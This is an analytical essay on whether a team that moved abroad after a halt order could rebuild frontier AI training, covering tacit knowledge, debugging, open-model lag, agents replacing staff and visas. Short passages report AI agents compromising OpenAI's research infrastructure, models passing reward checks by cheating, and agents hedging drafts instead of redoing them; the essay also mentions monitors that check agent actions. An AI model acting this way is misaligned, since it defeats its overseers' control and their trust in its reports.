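When TSMC moved its own technology to Arizona, it had full access to its own documents but still brought several hundred American recruits to Taiwan for training, many for a year or more. In July 2023 its chairman, Mark Liu, said that production would slip from 2024 to 2025 because too few local workers knew how to install the equipment, and that TSMC was sending technicians from Taiwan to help. In the summer of 2024, about half of the 2,200 employees in Arizona had come from Taiwan.

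Production began at the end of 2024. The head of TSMC's American business had already said that the share of usable chips in trial production was about four percentage points higher than in comparable Taiwanese factories. So the company did transfer its know-how successfully, but it needed a very large group of experienced staff on site to do it. Tacit knowledge does not explain the whole delay, since TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, has also blamed permits and local building rules, and the company had visa trouble.

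### Cases where written knowledge went further

The best-known experiment suggesting that written knowledge can be enough took place at Livermore. In 1964 the laboratory hired two young physicists with doctorates and asked them to design a nuclear weapon from public information, with computer support. A third joined a year later (Wellerstein 2012, *Weekly Document 8*). By April 1967 they had a design that the laboratory judged credible. The National Security Archive (2025), which published newly declassified records of the experiment, quotes one participant calling it "truly a do-it-yourself project".

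However, they produced only a design. The organisers left out engineering and manufacture, where the Soviet and British programmes had most of their trouble. The young physicists could also ask the laboratory's staff to run experiments for them, provided these used openly available techniques. The result is good evidence that a few able people can work out principles from public sources, but we can infer little from it about whether they could have built anything.

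Some groups reinvented a technology without learning it from its inventors. Collins noted that a British defence laboratory and a French one were no more than six months behind the Canadians in building the more complicated version of the TEA laser. The French and Chinese weapons programmes succeeded without extensive contact with anyone who had designed a weapon before, and the first tests of all the programmes outside the United States seem to have worked. If tacit knowledge had been indispensable, these programmes should have failed more often.

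Part of the explanation is that the later programmes knew a nuclear weapon could be built. In 1945 the Soviet government made its modest research effort urgent after seeing that the American weapon worked. Many people in France believed that only a superpower could build one, but the British test of 1952 weakened that belief. Latecomers also knew which approaches had worked, so they could concentrate on one of them. A team repeating a known AI training run could do the same.

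Organisations that had already been through one programme learned the next step more easily. Four countries followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs, and three of them did so faster than the Americans had. This fits MacKenzie and Spinardi's view that tacit knowledge matters most at the first step.

The tacit knowledge a technique requires also changes as equipment improves. Dennis describes how, in the early days of PCR, a method for copying DNA, each laboratory depended on a technician with what biologists called "golden hands". Manufacturers later built much of that skill into machines that laboratories can now buy and learn to use. But buying equipment has not always been enough. Iraq spent heavily on foreign technology for its nuclear programme before 1991 and still lacked skilled staff to use it.

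The studies probably exaggerate the difficulty somewhat, because sociologists choose to study transfers that went badly, and easy ones give them little to write about. Dennis concludes that lacking a stock of tacit knowledge does not stop a programme, but leads to more early failures, higher costs and a later finish. That is a fair reading of the evidence here, provided the programme has money and time to spare.

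### What made people hard to replace

Experienced people mattered most where the work needed physical craft. Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley published many papers on the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, but other laboratories often could not build one without hiring his students, according to Dennis. Technicians in Arizona had to install machines that few local workers had seen. Written instructions for this kind of work leave out much of what an experienced person notices by eye or touch.

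Experts were also hard to replace when feedback was rare or hard to interpret. A TEA laser either worked or did not, and when one failed, its builders had few clues about why. Full weapons tests were expensive and few, so designers took years to learn which predictions to trust. Beginners need an expert much less when they can try something many times a day and see what went wrong.

Practised skill also fades when people stop using it. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggested that two generations without designing weapons might be enough to lose the skill, and Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats its erosion as one factor that would make disarmament hard to reverse. A halt order lasting a few years would be too short to cause that loss, but it would stop the full-size runs on which AI staff learn the rarest parts of the job.

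Secrecy also made knowledge depend on particular people. The TEA laser builders withheld details from competitors, so a newcomer needed a friend in the right laboratory. In a large project, people who see only their own part can each remember it completely and still be unable to rebuild the whole after they leave, as the British found. If a relocated AI team had to hide its work, as Ouagrham-Gormley found covert weapons programmes did, its members would find it harder to fill gaps in their knowledge by asking outsiders.

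## How much frontier training know-how is undocumented?

People can learn some parts of frontier training quickly from written sources. Small experiments finish in hours and give clear results, and thousands of researchers publish theirs. A full-size run takes weeks or months and costs too much to repeat, and even its operators find its signals hard to interpret. Most unpublished know-how probably concerns these large runs and the data and tasks that developers build for them.

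### Choosing settings without a full-size test

Before a training run, researchers have to choose its hyperparameters, which are settings the model does not learn. For example, the learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights, and the batch size controls how much data each step uses.

Large companies test these choices in stages. Yi Tay worked on language models at Google before co-founding the start-up Reka in 2023. Tay's *Training great LLMs entirely from ground up in the wilderness as a startup* describes the usual sequence as training models of 1, 8, 64 and then 300 billion parameters, carrying the best settings from each size to the next. A team that cannot afford this has to change many settings at once and rely on intuition.

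Settings also affect each other. Adam, a common method for updating the weights, scales each step by a running average of recent gradients, which indicate the direction to move each weight. Engineers who increase the batch size during a run usually increase the learning rate too. The running average takes time to catch up, so the steps are briefly too large and the loss (the model's prediction error) jumps, as *COPUS* (2026) explains. An engineer who doesn't know this may look for a fault instead of waiting a few steps for the loss to recover. This know-how is now in print, so a relocated team would not have to rely on anyone's memory for it.

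### Recognising a failing run

A sudden jump in the loss is called a loss spike. Some spikes disappear by themselves and others ruin the run, so engineers have to decide whether to step in. Going back to an earlier saved state unnecessarily wastes computing, but carrying on with a damaged model may waste much more.

During the GPT-4.5 run, things that looked very bad to OpenAI's staff often turned out fine. One of them said on the podcast that this happened "probably about half the time", according to Lockwood's notes. He added that if it were any less, they would not be looking closely enough.

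Some false alarms come from the software. When engineers training Mellum 2, a model from the software company JetBrains, moved the run to a different cluster, one of their readings shifted even though the model had not changed. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces the shift to how the training program, Megatron-LM, adds up that quantity.

By contrast, when loss spiked during training of the MIST chemistry models, it never recovered, so a spike ruined the run. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) describes how the group training them found the cause by experiment. The spikes appeared on three generations of Nvidia chip in several supercomputers, which ruled out the hardware. Networks with fewer than ten layers never had them, and deeper ones seemed to have them more often. The spikes stopped after the group changed where the network rescales its signals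 and shortened the optimiser's memory of past gradients. An outside team can therefore rediscover this sort of knowledge, but the MIST models were small enough to train many times.

### The torch.sum bug

The best-documented fault in a frontier run is one OpenAI found while training GPT-4.5. Three of the people involved described it in the podcast mentioned earlier. The written accounts are second-hand and partly machine-generated, but they agree on the main points.

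OpenAI's engineers wrote most of the run's kernels themselves in Triton, a language for programming these chips. For a few unusual cases that barely affected speed, they used ready-made functions from PyTorch, a public software library used in much AI research. One was torch.sum, which adds up a list of numbers.

After the run started, the team saw several seemingly unrelated problems. Some results were wrong, and the job crashed perhaps once in a hundred or a thousand steps. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, called crashes that rare "very easy to dismiss", because engineers can restart the job and carry on. The team had a rule against ignoring them.

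The team then had to work out what kind of fault it had. OpenAI had built monitoring tools to help its engineers tell apart a broken chip, corrupted data, a mistake in the machine learning, and a race condition, where the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. Several people investigated different theories, and the group voted on the most likely one. The correct theory, a fault in PyTorch's addition function, got the fewest votes, according to Deciphr AI. That is understandable, since so many people use PyTorch that one would expect somebody else to have noticed the fault.

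An engineer found the bug by reading the code and noticing that the run used a path inside torch.sum that most users never reach. On rare data patterns, this path read or wrote memory it should not have, according to *Inside OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Pre-Training* (2025), a machine-made summary. The team corrected the faulty line, and all the outstanding problems disappeared at once.

Error messages are often little help with faults of this type. The chip runs its tasks separately from the main program, so the program may report an illegal memory access only later, while doing something else, and point to the wrong line of code. vLLM (2025), which makes software for running finished models, warns its users about this.

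Very little of what OpenAI learned about this bug would matter to a team abroad, which could use a corrected version of PyTorch. The useful know-how was in how OpenAI's team searched for the bug. It took rare crashes seriously, had tools for narrowing down the cause, and had someone who knew which few operations relied on outside code. Staff who moved abroad would bring their habits with them but not the tools, which would stay with the company's other software.

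Other developers have started to automate such searches. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run on about a thousand chips at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. An alarm went off after more than 3,000 steps, and expert engineers spent five days repeating experiments and swapping kernels without finding the cause. It was a race condition that corrupted a few rows of numbers on a single chip when rare combinations of tokens came up. By the time the problem was clear from the loss, most of the chips held bad numbers.

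ByteDance's tool compares the suspect run with a second run that should do the same calculations. It records a short fingerprint of the numbers at each stage of the model in both runs and finds the first stage where the fingerprints differ. In this case, the two runs had exactly the same loss at step 3,080. At step 3,081 their losses, which were between 4 and 5, differed by about 0.00001, too little to see on a chart. Zhou and colleagues report that the tool has helped diagnose 20 bugs in eight months and cut diagnosis time from days to minutes. A team without such a tool can still do the work by hand, but it would need its best people for days at a time.

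### Faults in the hardware

Most hardware faults are easier to diagnose. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) covers three months of incidents in the company's language-model training. Most produced an error message, and ByteDance's systems usually detected these within about a minute and found the faulty machine in 2 to 15 minutes. But more than 10% of incidents produced no error message. The job froze, slowed down or behaved strangely, and engineers struggled to find out why. Chips also sometimes return wrong numbers without reporting an error. ByteDance considers this problem, known as silent data corruption, critical in training.

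Software, much of it public, can handle the common faults, so the scarce skill is dealing with the uncommon ones. Part of this skill is specific to a site. Engineers learn which machines in a cluster are unreliable and what goes wrong with its network, and that knowledge would be useless in another country.

### Filtering data and designing tasks

Mistakes in the training data can look like faults in the run. Two early loss spikes in the Mellum 2 run came from stretches of text with almost no variety, in some cases a single repeated token. Later, the loss dipped 16 times at regular intervals in each phase of training. The developers had divided the data for each phase into 16 parts and sorted it in a way that put duplicates at about the same place in every part, and repeated text was easier to predict. They checked that the dips did no harm and left them alone.

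To measure progress, staff also need test text that does not overlap with the training text. Otherwise, a change that only makes the model memorise better will seem to make it more intelligent. According to Lockwood's notes, OpenAI's best test during the GPT-4.5 project was its own codebase, which staff knew was not on the internet. A team that left without the company's code would therefore lose its best measure of progress as well as its software.

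Reinforcement learning is the least documented part of the work. The method is public, but it is hard to choose problems that the model solves only sometimes, and to write automatic checks that it cannot pass by cheating, for instance by producing the expected output without doing the task. Josh McGrath, who works on post-training at OpenAI, thinks recent progress has come from better data, more trustworthy signals and more efficient use of tokens rather than new optimisation methods, according to the description of his interview in Latent Space's *[State of Post-Training] From GPT-4.1 to 5.1* (2025). If he is right, the published algorithms are the less valuable part of the knowledge. That is one insider's opinion, though, and there seems to be no open record of how a leading developer builds and tests its tasks.

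### What developers have written down

Pretraining is much better documented. Between late 2021 and January 2022, Meta trained OPT-175B, a model about as large as GPT-3, on 992 Nvidia chips. In May 2022 it published its engineers' logbook from the run, which is unusual in including wrong guesses and dead ends as well as solutions. Meta's paper on the model reported at least 35 manual restarts in two months because of hardware failures. When the loss became unstable, the engineers lowered the learning rate and restarted. Google's PaLM team, working at about the same time, saw roughly 20 loss spikes. According to *COPUS*, the team went back about 100 steps before each spike and skipped the batch of data that had triggered it.

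Developers have since turned such improvisation into rules. For the open model K2-V2, a program flagged any step whose loss was far outside the recent range (a z-score above 5). According to *K2-V2* (2025), the developers returned to an earlier state only for wide spikes and let narrow ones recover on their own. They also counted spikes on branches of the run that they later abandoned, and found that the vast majority came in the first 40% of training.

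The follow-up, *K2-Horizon* (2026), reports that in six runs that kept the learning rate at its peak, only 43% to 67% of spikes came in the first 40% of training, compared with the 40% expected if spikes were spread evenly. Only the smallest model in the family, whose learning rate fell gradually, had the early concentration, with 91%. The rule from the first record probably applies to one kind of learning-rate schedule, which a single run could not have shown. A newcomer who had read only that record would expect the later part of a run to be calm, but an experienced person has seen enough runs to be suspicious of such rules.

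*K2-Horizon* also shows how much ordinary papers leave out. In the first phase of its largest run (375 billion parameters), 69% of the spikes were on branches that the developers discarded, so a loss curve for the finished model alone would not show them.

Teaching material has improved too. In October 2025 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, published *The Smol Training Playbook*, a guide of more than 200 pages based on its work on SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters. It covers architecture, data, small experiments, the main run and post-training. In August 2026 Argonne National Laboratory (2026), a US government laboratory, taught a course that included how to divide a model among chips. The laboratory advised first giving every chip a full copy of the model and different data, which adds almost no overhead. The next step is to split individual layers between chips, which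 requires constant communication, and the last is to split the model by depth, which needs careful scheduling.

A capable engineer could now use public sources to learn most of what it takes to pretrain a medium-sized model, but few public sources cover training at the largest scale. No developer seems to have published a log of a frontier training run. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that commercial interests increasingly keep new algorithmic insights from being published.

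### What Yi Tay lost by leaving Google

Tay's account of his time at Reka is the closest public description of what experienced researchers lose when they leave a large company's systems. He had trained models on Google's own chips (TPUs) with its internal software, and in March 2024 he described starting again with rented Nvidia chips.

Tay was most surprised by how unreliable clusters could be. Reka rented from several providers, and quality varied enormously even among clusters with the same type of chip. Some were merely annoying to use, while others failed every few hours, and Tay could not tell in advance which he would get. Some had storage so slow that saving the model's state could time out. One provider accidentally deleted saved states, and others delivered months late. At Google, the training job for UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model whose development Tay co-led, once ran for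 a month without failing after someone accidentally left it on.

Tay also no longer had Google's internal software. The public versions of Google's training code had little support outside the company, and colleagues who had not worked there found them hard to use. Reka chose PyTorch instead, and Tay spent his first months struggling with tools that were standard in the rest of the industry. The team wrote its own monitoring tools and method of saving progress, and eventually installed a custom file system.

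Reka could not afford the staged tests used at Google, so it ran only a few small experiments before training its 7- and 21-billion-parameter models. Tay credits the team's intuition from earlier jobs with narrowing the search for a training recipe. He also warns that a good recipe from one employer does not transfer cleanly to another, because differences in infrastructure and data can change the result. He says Reka built everything from scratch and matched Google's Gemini Pro and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in less than a year.

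Those two models were well short of the frontier, since GPT-4 was a year old when Tay wrote. He was also promoting his own company, but his account is detailed and unflattering enough to be credible. It suggests that leaving deprived his team more of tools and dependable machines than of knowledge of how to train models. He returned to Google DeepMind after about a year and a half and now leads its Gemini team in Singapore, according to his website.

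Reka's founders left legally and could hire freely and rent compute from anyone. A team that moved after a halt order might find providers wary of renting to it, which would worsen the cluster problem.

### What the open-model lag shows

Woodruff argues in the Redwood Research essay that the expertise people carry in their heads is probably not enough to compete with American rivals. But other developers catch up quickly without access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's files. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its index of general capability, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate put the lag at three months.

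The lag is not just a product of easy benchmarks. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) think that recent Chinese models such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. That would be hard to explain if the important know-how existed only in a few people's heads in San Francisco.

But four months is an average on one measure. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models trailed by about seven months on a test of understanding furniture assembly from photographs. A developer that matches an older model also still trails the newest one. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a widely used index, the same as GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier, but the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5, already scored 60. Some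 comparisons on private tests, which developers cannot train towards, have found nearly twice the lag that public tests show.

The bigger problem is that the companies catching up differ greatly from a small group of emigrants. They have their own code, data, clusters and experience, and many have staff who used to work for American developers. They also read published papers and can use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation lets a developer copy some results of another company's know-how without learning how the company got them, but it works much less well for going further than for catching up. A relocated team could use it too if a stronger model was available, but after a halt order covering every American developer there might be no new American model to copy.

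How quickly developers catch up has also varied with the kind of advance. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, developers of open models took more than a year to match GPT-4, while DeepSeek's R1 appeared four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, though it did not fully catch up. Reasoning models relied on a training method that was comparatively cheap to try once people knew it worked.

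Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure the value of company know-how directly. They used the scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test. They modelled each score (as log-odds) as the sum of effects from the amount of computing, the release period and the developer, plus whatever those three left unexplained. Ten times as much computing raised the log-odds by 0.79, which would take a model from 50% to about 69%.

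At the frontier, compute accounted for 80% to 90% of performance. The developer's identity explained 14% to 18% of the differences in performance across all models, and mattered more for small models than for the leading ones. DeepSeek, for example, got as much performance from each unit of compute as small developers would have got from 2.3. By the same formula, this advantage would raise a model's performance from 50% to about 57%.

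This is good news for a relocated team with plenty of chips, but it does not settle how much people matter. By the end of the period, the leading models used 5,000 times more computing. Using that much takes skill, but the method attributes the resulting gain to computing. The developer effect also includes datasets, which are company property rather than knowledge in people's heads. The data end in early 2025, before developers relied so heavily on reinforcement learning, the part of the work with the fewest public records.

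Woodruff is therefore probably right about a team that has to compete immediately, from memory alone, against companies that still have everything. But the evidence on lag suggests that the team's disadvantage shrinks within a year or so if it has enough chips and enough of the right people.

### Secrecy inside companies, and the files that offset it

Companies also keep secrets from their own staff. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had restricted access to its most sensitive projects. During work on o1, staff in shared offices could discuss it only with colleagues formally admitted to the project. Little public information exists about how far other developers restrict access, or how finely they divide knowledge of a single training run among staff.

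This kind of secrecy increases the number of people who have to move. If a company has kept work on data and network design separate, a team abroad needs two people to cover them instead of one, and those two may never have discussed how their work fits together. The search for the torch.sum bug worked because people from different specialisms could compare theories.

Governments can also restrict which staff have access to a developer's work. According to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter in June 2026 that restricted access to Claude Fable 5 from abroad and by foreign nationals inside the United States, and the company took the model offline. A similar rule on training methods would force a developer to split its research staff by nationality.

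A team that can take written files with it needs fewer people, though Woodruff says taking a company's intellectual property would be illegal. The code records the settings that worked, often without the reasons. Notes and chat archives are more likely to include the reasons and the failures. Having these in writing matters because people who remember a conclusion may still have to repeat the experiments behind it, as the British weapons scientists found after leaving their papers in America.

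AI could make such archives more useful. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) presents evidence that language models can work out unwritten rules from experts' decisions and explain them to novices. This might also work on years of messages between training engineers, though nobody seems to have published a test.

### What a team would lose without its records

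The table estimates how long each task would take a core team rebuilding last year's frontier model without its old employer's files, assuming the team has every necessary specialist and enough chips. The times are rough judgements rather than measurements, and they do not add up to a total because the tasks overlap.

| Know-how | What the team still has | Extra time without records |
|---|---|---|
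| Training software and cluster tools | Public frameworks, and a memory of the old design | 2–4 months, longer on a bad cluster |
| Hyperparameters and network design | The main choices, and published recipes | 1–3 months of small runs |
| Diagnosing faults | Nearly all of the skill, but none of the tools | 1–2 months |
| Pretraining data | The principles, but not the filtered data or private tests | 3–6 months |
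| Reinforcement-learning tasks | The principles, but not the tasks and checks | 4–9 months |

Altogether, a team without records would probably need six to twelve months to prepare for a full-size run, compared with two or three for a team that had its code, data and notes. Reka took less than a year with far fewer resources, but had a less ambitious goal. OpenAI spent about a year preparing for GPT-4.5 even with all its records, though it was attempting something new. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two either way, and reinforcement learning is the most uncertain part because outsiders know little about it.

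The estimate also assumes that all the important staff moved. Without its reinforcement-learning specialists, the team would have to rediscover the principles as well as rebuild the tasks, and public records would help it least in this area.

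## Could AI systems do the work of staff who stay behind?

A relocated team that lacked some of its specialists could try to use research agents in their place. Agents already do much of the coding and routine experimentation at Anthropic and OpenAI, so a team that had them could probably manage with fewer people. But both companies report that people still direct the work, and the companies' agents may not be available in the host state.

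### What the developers report

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May, up from a few percent before February 2025. Anthropic's prospectus gives 90% for September. These shares are a poor guide to how many people the company could do without, because engineers still choose what to build and then check the result. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much as they would without AI, which the company also thinks is somewhat too high.

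Anthropic gave a more cautious estimate in its August risk report. The company considered its AI research significantly faster because of AI, but did not yet believe the research was moving twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

In September Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index, which uses an Epoch AI scale running from level 0, where people do everything, to level 5, where AI works with no human involved. At level 3 AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

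Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records and used its own models to make the ratings, so the result depends partly on how generously Claude rates its own contribution. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own staff, which may make an independent check possible. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* still cited the August rating.

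OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had built an automated research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

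The agents also needed help with long tasks. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. That figure excludes failed tasks, and OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge which tasks had succeeded.

### What independent researchers found

Outside researchers have found that AI agents are much better at engineering than at research judgement. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented chips for experiments. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's version as a conference reviewer would. The two versions scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear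 rejections.

The agents did nearly all of the engineering. They repaired broken machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote up the results, although 9 of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors. Their first ideas resembled those of the human authors, but the agents dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak tests. When automated reviewers rejected their drafts, they added caveats instead of starting again. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

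Two papers are a small sample, the graders knew that AI had written the work, and some of the organisers have publicly doubted that runaway self-improvement is imminent. However, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using different agent software, failed in much the same way on one of the tasks.

How much this weakness matters to a relocated team depends on the team's goal. Rebuilding last year's model is mostly engineering, while staying at the frontier involves more of the choices that the agents made badly. Anthropic argues that even at the frontier, most progress is incremental and comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research.

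Agents would matter far more if they could keep speeding up their own improvement. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in staff or chips. The question is relevant to a small team abroad, which might struggle to add either.

In their model, progress accelerates by itself if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

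- The return to research effort is about 1, because research inputs and the efficiency of training algorithms have both roughly tripled each year.
- The response of capability to better algorithms is about 6.5. Making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds roughly 6.5 points on Epoch AI's capability index.
- The response of research effort to capability is the share by which each extra index point raises that effort. Nobody has measured it well.

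The last quantity must therefore exceed 1 divided by 6.5, or about 15%. Claude gained 16 index points between February 2025 and the release of Opus 4.8. If Anthropic's staff became four times as productive in that time, as the poll suggests, each point raised their productivity by about 9%, because 1.09 to the 16th power is roughly 4. Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation and think the return is rising. On present evidence, though, a team with a fixed number of staff and chips could not rely on its agents to make up for both.

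### Which roles agents can cover

AI agents do best on tasks with a clear goal and a quick way to test the result. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude's average speed-up rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns that the result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Still, the task resembles the work of the kernel engineers whom frontier developers are keen to hire.

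Agents could also cover some night shifts during long training runs. OpenAI's researchers used agents much more for monitoring runs and for technical help in August than in January. An agent that watched the readings and woke an engineer when necessary would reduce the strain on a team working in a single time zone.

The evidence on whether AI systems can find faults is mixed. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, Claude tested one setting at a time and traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag in about two hours. The company says this would normally have taken two to three days. But Cunningham and colleagues note that AI systems have low pass rates on complex debugging problems in developers' own tests. The flag crashed jobs reliably, so each of Claude's tests gave a clear result. Agents would probably have found the torch.sum bug in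 OpenAI's GPT-4.5 run much harder to trace, because it gave no such clear signal.

Interpreting ambiguous results still depends on people. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a detour, and had its models suggest what to do next. A separate model, which could see how the session ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In another 127 cases, where the researcher had made a strong move, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. So agents may help catch an expert's mistakes but are a poor replacement for the expert.

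People also set the priorities. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of the text that OpenAI's agents produced, and OpenAI says its staff still choose which ideas to pursue and when to scale up or stop. Dealing with suppliers would be especially hard to hand over to AI after a move, because someone has to persuade a nervous data-centre operator to rent out chips, sign the contract, and get the manufacturer to fix faulty firmware.

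Agents also create some work. Anthropic's engineers now struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it. Agents need containing too. In July OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Anthropic automatically checks every agent action on its main internal platform and refers about 50 cases a week to people, according to Mint. A relocated team would need someone to build and run such controls.

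### A worked example

Suppose a core team has 50 people, which is within the range estimated earlier for rebuilding last year's model without the old employer's files. Each person works 40 hours a week. Eight roles, such as preparing data, have five people each, and another ten roles, such as dealing with the chip supplier, have one specialist each.

Agents then take over the same share of hours in every role, and people spend one hour checking for every five hours the agents take over. The checking time is a guess. The two shares, a quarter and a half, roughly match a METR survey, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, in which technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. At face value, they would need 29% to 50% fewer hours for the same output.

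| | No agents | Agents take a quarter of the hours | Agents take half of the hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human hours per week, including checking | 2,000 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| People in the eight larger roles | 40 | 32 | 24 |
| Sole specialists | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Core team | 50 | 42 | 34 |
| Core team plus a backup for each sole specialist | 60 | 52 | 44 |
| Roles that need at least one person | 18 | 18 | 18 |

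When agents take half of the hours, human hours fall by 40%, but the team shrinks by only 32% and the number of roles stays the same. Each sole specialist has 16 spare hours a week, but can use them to cover another role only if they understand it. A role disappears only when agents can do all of it, and Anthropic rated none of its R&D work as fully autonomous.

The result depends on how long checking takes. If checking took half as long as the work, handing over half the hours would leave a team of 42. But agents might also help one specialist learn a neighbouring job. If the sole specialists could all cover for one another, six people could handle the ten roles, and the team of 34 would shrink to 30. Nobody seems to have measured how often agents help specialists in this way.

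### Agents as carriers of know-how

Agents may also supply knowledge that the missing staff would have provided. At OpenAI, researchers can now get from agents some of the help they once had to ask colleagues for. Several teams there used to hold office hours to help researchers with failing experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal support channels also fell, and OpenAI does not think the questions moved to another channel run by people. Its staff say that agents are very good at fixing problems with internal research infrastructure.

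An agent could get this knowledge by searching the company's code, documents and messages while it works, but it would lose the knowledge if it lost access to those files. The developer could also train the model on internal code, incident reports and records of past runs, which would store some of the knowledge in the model's weights. If a later run showed a similar fault, the model could then suggest the explanation that engineers had found before, without access to the original report. OpenAI does not say how much each method contributes.

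The distinction matters for relocation because the weights are a single set of files, and anyone who took the weights of a model trained on internal records would also take a compressed, imperfect copy of those records. Such a model could combine knowledge that a secretive company had divided among several teams, unless the company had divided the training material in the same way. It would still lack whatever nobody had written down, except where it could infer experts' unwritten rules from their recorded decisions. It might also confidently give wrong answers, and much of what it had learned about particular machines would be useless in a new data centre.

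Heavy use of agents may also erode what staff know. One Anthropic employee quoted in the company's essay said it had been "~5 months since I last wrote any code myself". Another described days when everything broke and they realised they no longer knew what they had been doing. Like weapons designers who stop designing, engineers who now mostly supervise agents could lose some of their skill. If they moved abroad without their agents, they might work more slowly than people with the same jobs did in 2024.

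### Getting agents in the host state

The running cost would probably not stop a well-funded team. By mid-August OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of agent time a day, at the prices outside customers pay, and a user at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. At those rates, 34 people working 250 days a year would use between $5 million and $60 million of agent time. But agents use chips that could otherwise run experiments. The share of OpenAI's research computing used by internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months, according to a company statement that Cunningham and colleagues quote.

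Access to a good model is the harder problem. One option is to rent an American model over the internet, but the US government could cut off access, as its June restrictions on Claude Fable 5 showed. Customers may also get a weaker research agent than the developer's own staff have. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research.

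The team could also take its old employer's weights and run them on its own chips. That would give it the agents it was used to, with whatever internal know-how they had learned. But the company guards its weights, and the home state could put them under legal control.

Open-weight models are the hardest option for governments to block, because nobody can recall a file that people have already downloaded. They would lack the old employer's know-how, and they trail the best closed models by some months. That lag could make a large difference, because in six months Claude went from leading less than 1% of Anthropic's R&D to leading 26%. Staff leaving a Chinese developer that publishes its models would be better placed, because they could legally download their former employer's weights.

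A team that replaced people with agents would therefore need fewer visas but depend more on model weights and chips. If the team were American and used the best agents, the US government could restrict its access to both. The team would have needed chips for training anyway, so its main new dependence would be on the weights.

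## How long do visas and work permits take?

The people whom research agents cannot replace need the host state's permission to enter and work. Several governments aim to decide on a skilled worker within two to four weeks of receiving a complete application. Moving a whole team takes longer, because the team needs an employer in the host state and some members' applications will run late. These estimates assume that the home state lets people leave and that they agree to go.

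### Routes in seven host states

The table separates the processing times governments state from those found in official statistics or reported by advisers or applicants. "As of" gives the date of the official guidance.

| Host state | Route, and who qualifies | Stated time | Reported time | Can work start before approval? | Family | As of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Golden Visa: specialists with a degree, a local contract and a salary of about AED 30,000 a month | 5 working days for work and residence permits in Dubai | – | No | Spouse and children | 2024–25 |
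| Saudi Arabia | Premium Residency for special talent: scientists, researchers and executives above salary floors | – | – | No | Spouse and children | 2025 |
| Singapore | Employment Pass: a job with a local employer or sponsor | 10 business days, or 6 weeks if the employer is not registered there | Up to 3 months, in one case | No | Passes for families, above a salary floor | December 2026 |
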